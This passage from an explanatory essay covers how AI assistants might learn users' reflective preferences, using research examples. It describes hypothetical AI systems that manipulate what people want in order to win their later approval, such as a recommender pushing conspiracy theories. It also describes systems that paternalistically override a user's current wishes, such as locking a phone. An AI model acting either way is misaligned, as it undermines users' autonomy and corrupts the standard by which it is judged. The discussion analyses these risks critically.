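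The kind of question people are asked also matters. Ellis and Huang's participants had to write general rules, while Blair and colleagues' participants judged particular cases and gave reasons. A sleep assistant could ask for particular decisions, such as when to lock the phone tonight, at a calm moment, at nine instead of eleven. The person would still be making choices, and those choices would have the detail that general instructions tend to lack.

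Letting people decide how an AI learns about them may not be enough. Among the participants for whom one source worked better, 56% picked the better one, which is not significantly different from chance.

Models may also differ in how they resolve conflicts between instructions and habits. When the two led to different predictions, a copy of Claude given both followed the instructions 67% of the time, compared with 49% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Ellis and Huang suggest that this reflects how the companies train their models, but they did not test this, and each model faced its own set of conflicts.

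### When the system can change the person who judges it

All these methods treat the person's reflective judgement as something to discover. But a system that talks to someone every day could also change that judgement, and then do well by a standard it helped create. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Diana, who is tired and scrolling on the couch. Her AI personal trainer can leave her alone or nudge her to exercise. While she's tired, she rates being left alone at 10 and a nudge at −100. A nudge makes her energetic, and then she rates nudges at 100 and being left alone at −100. She applies these new ratings even to times when she is tired, though she knows she won't want a nudge then.

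Suppose the trainer has five opportunities to nudge her. It could leave her alone every time, so that she stays tired, or nudge her every time, so that she is energetic from the second opportunity onwards. The totals depend on which Diana does the rating:

| Who rates the five occasions | Always leave her alone | Always nudge |
|---|---|---|
| Diana when tired | 50 | −500 |
| Diana when energetic | −500 | 500 |
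| Diana as she is on each occasion | 50 | 300 |
| Diana as she is at the end | 50 | 500 |

A system that serves Diana's initial preferences will leave her on the couch, while one that maximises her final approval will nudge her. Many people would probably side with the energetic Diana, since she resembles the person who wishes they had gone to sleep.

However, Diana's ratings are the same as those of Bob, who hates the first conspiracy theory a system shows him and welcomes the rest. Carroll and colleagues use the two cases to show that no formula based only on such ratings can favour the later self for Diana and the earlier self for Bob. A developer has to add a reason why one change is an improvement and the other is not.

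Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose adding limits on how a system may change people. One of these, *reflective endorsement*, judges the whole course of events from the person's final standpoint:

dissatisfaction with what happened, judged by the person's final preferences ≤ a set tolerance

Dissatisfaction is high if, looking back, the person would have preferred a readily available alternative. This measure would detect a system that satisfied someone every evening but left them wishing they had spent the year differently.

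Final approval can't distinguish a system that served someone well from one that changed what they wanted. It doesn't settle Diana's case, because she would approve of either plan afterwards. The energetic Diana is glad the trainer nudged her, and the tired Diana is glad it left her alone. Bob also approves once he is a committed conspiracy theorist.

The timing of the final judgement can also matter. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A system can maximise his final approval by keeping him writing poetry until the last step and then letting him stop. His old ambition then returns, and he approves of all the poems he wrote. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that their condition depends on when the person judges, and suggest that it could instead require the person's endorsement over a longer period. That would reveal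 Derek's unhappiness if the period included his time as a poet.

Their other limits help distinguish Bob's case from Diana's. A system should not add factual errors to the beliefs that affect what people want. Promoting conspiracy theories would usually break that rule, but encouraging exercise need not. The system also should not create lasting conflict between someone's short-term wants and their deeper values. When it is unsure what they want, it should keep their options open.

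Some changes in preferences involve no false beliefs. Kanwal and Tran imagine a recommender that shows people more and more short, exciting videos until they lose interest in anything longer, though they may be content afterwards. For such cases, Kanwal and Tran would limit how far and how fast a system can move someone's preferences away from a baseline, meaning the preferences the person would have had under some comparison policy.

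The result can depend on the choice of baseline. Diana's new enthusiasm for exercise counts as influence by the AI if the baseline is no trainer at all, but it hardly counts if the baseline is a good human trainer, who would have changed her in much the same way. Kanwal and Tran say that the right baseline depends on the setting, and that a human tutor might be suitable in education. Their framework is a sketch without experiments, and it leaves developers to choose the baseline, the tolerances and the method of measuring preferences, which would largely determine what an AI system could do to its users.

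Carroll and colleagues tried to avoid such choices with a more cautious rule, under which a system may act only if every version of the person would consider the result at least as good as having no system. The rule protects Bob, but it prevents the system from nudging Diana off the couch, because she objects to nudges when she is tired. Kanwal and Tran criticise the rule for often recommending that the system do nothing. Carroll and colleagues accept that it is very conservative, but suggest that if no action is acceptable to every version of a person, developers should consider whether to build the system at all.

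### Acting against what someone says now

Even if the energetic Diana is right about exercise, the tired Diana has asked the trainer to leave her alone. Ignoring her would be paternalistic, a worry that Carroll and colleagues raise. The worry is greater with predicted reflection, because the system may act on a view that the person has never held. For example, it could lock the phone of someone who is happily scrolling because it predicted they would regret the evening. If its predictions were as accurate as those of Blair and colleagues' system on the farm, they would be wrong about a third of the time.

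Defenders of intervention can reply that leaving someone's preferences alone is not always respectful. Kanwal and Tran point to addiction, where a person's existing preferences may be part of the harm and intervention may be needed to protect their ability to run their own life. Doctors already distinguish a patient's considered refusal from one caused by coercion or illness. But that argument doesn't apply to cases like Diana's, because she is only tired and people are entitled to spend an evening on the couch.

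A system can also ask Diana beforehand what to do when her two selves disagree, so that it doesn't have to choose between them. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model has no explicit way for people to say which kinds of influence they accept, and suggest adding one. Diana might agree to at most one reminder an evening. The trainer would then be following what she had agreed to instead of its own theory of which self is better.

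An agreement made in advance does not remove the conflict entirely. Alice asked her assistant to refuse any later request for junk food, and then she asked for some. Always refusing would hold her to the agreement forever, even if she has since changed her mind for good reasons, but always giving in would make the agreement pointless. For a takeaway, a reasonable compromise is for the assistant to remind her of the agreement, wait 20 minutes, and order the food if she still wants it.

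How strongly a system intervenes should also depend on how much harm a mistake would do. An unnecessary reminder would irritate Diana for a moment, while a phone that refuses to unlock could stop her calling a friend who needs her. If the system is unsure what she would want on reflection, it can justify the reminder much more easily than the lock, and it can ask her the next day whether she was glad of the reminder.
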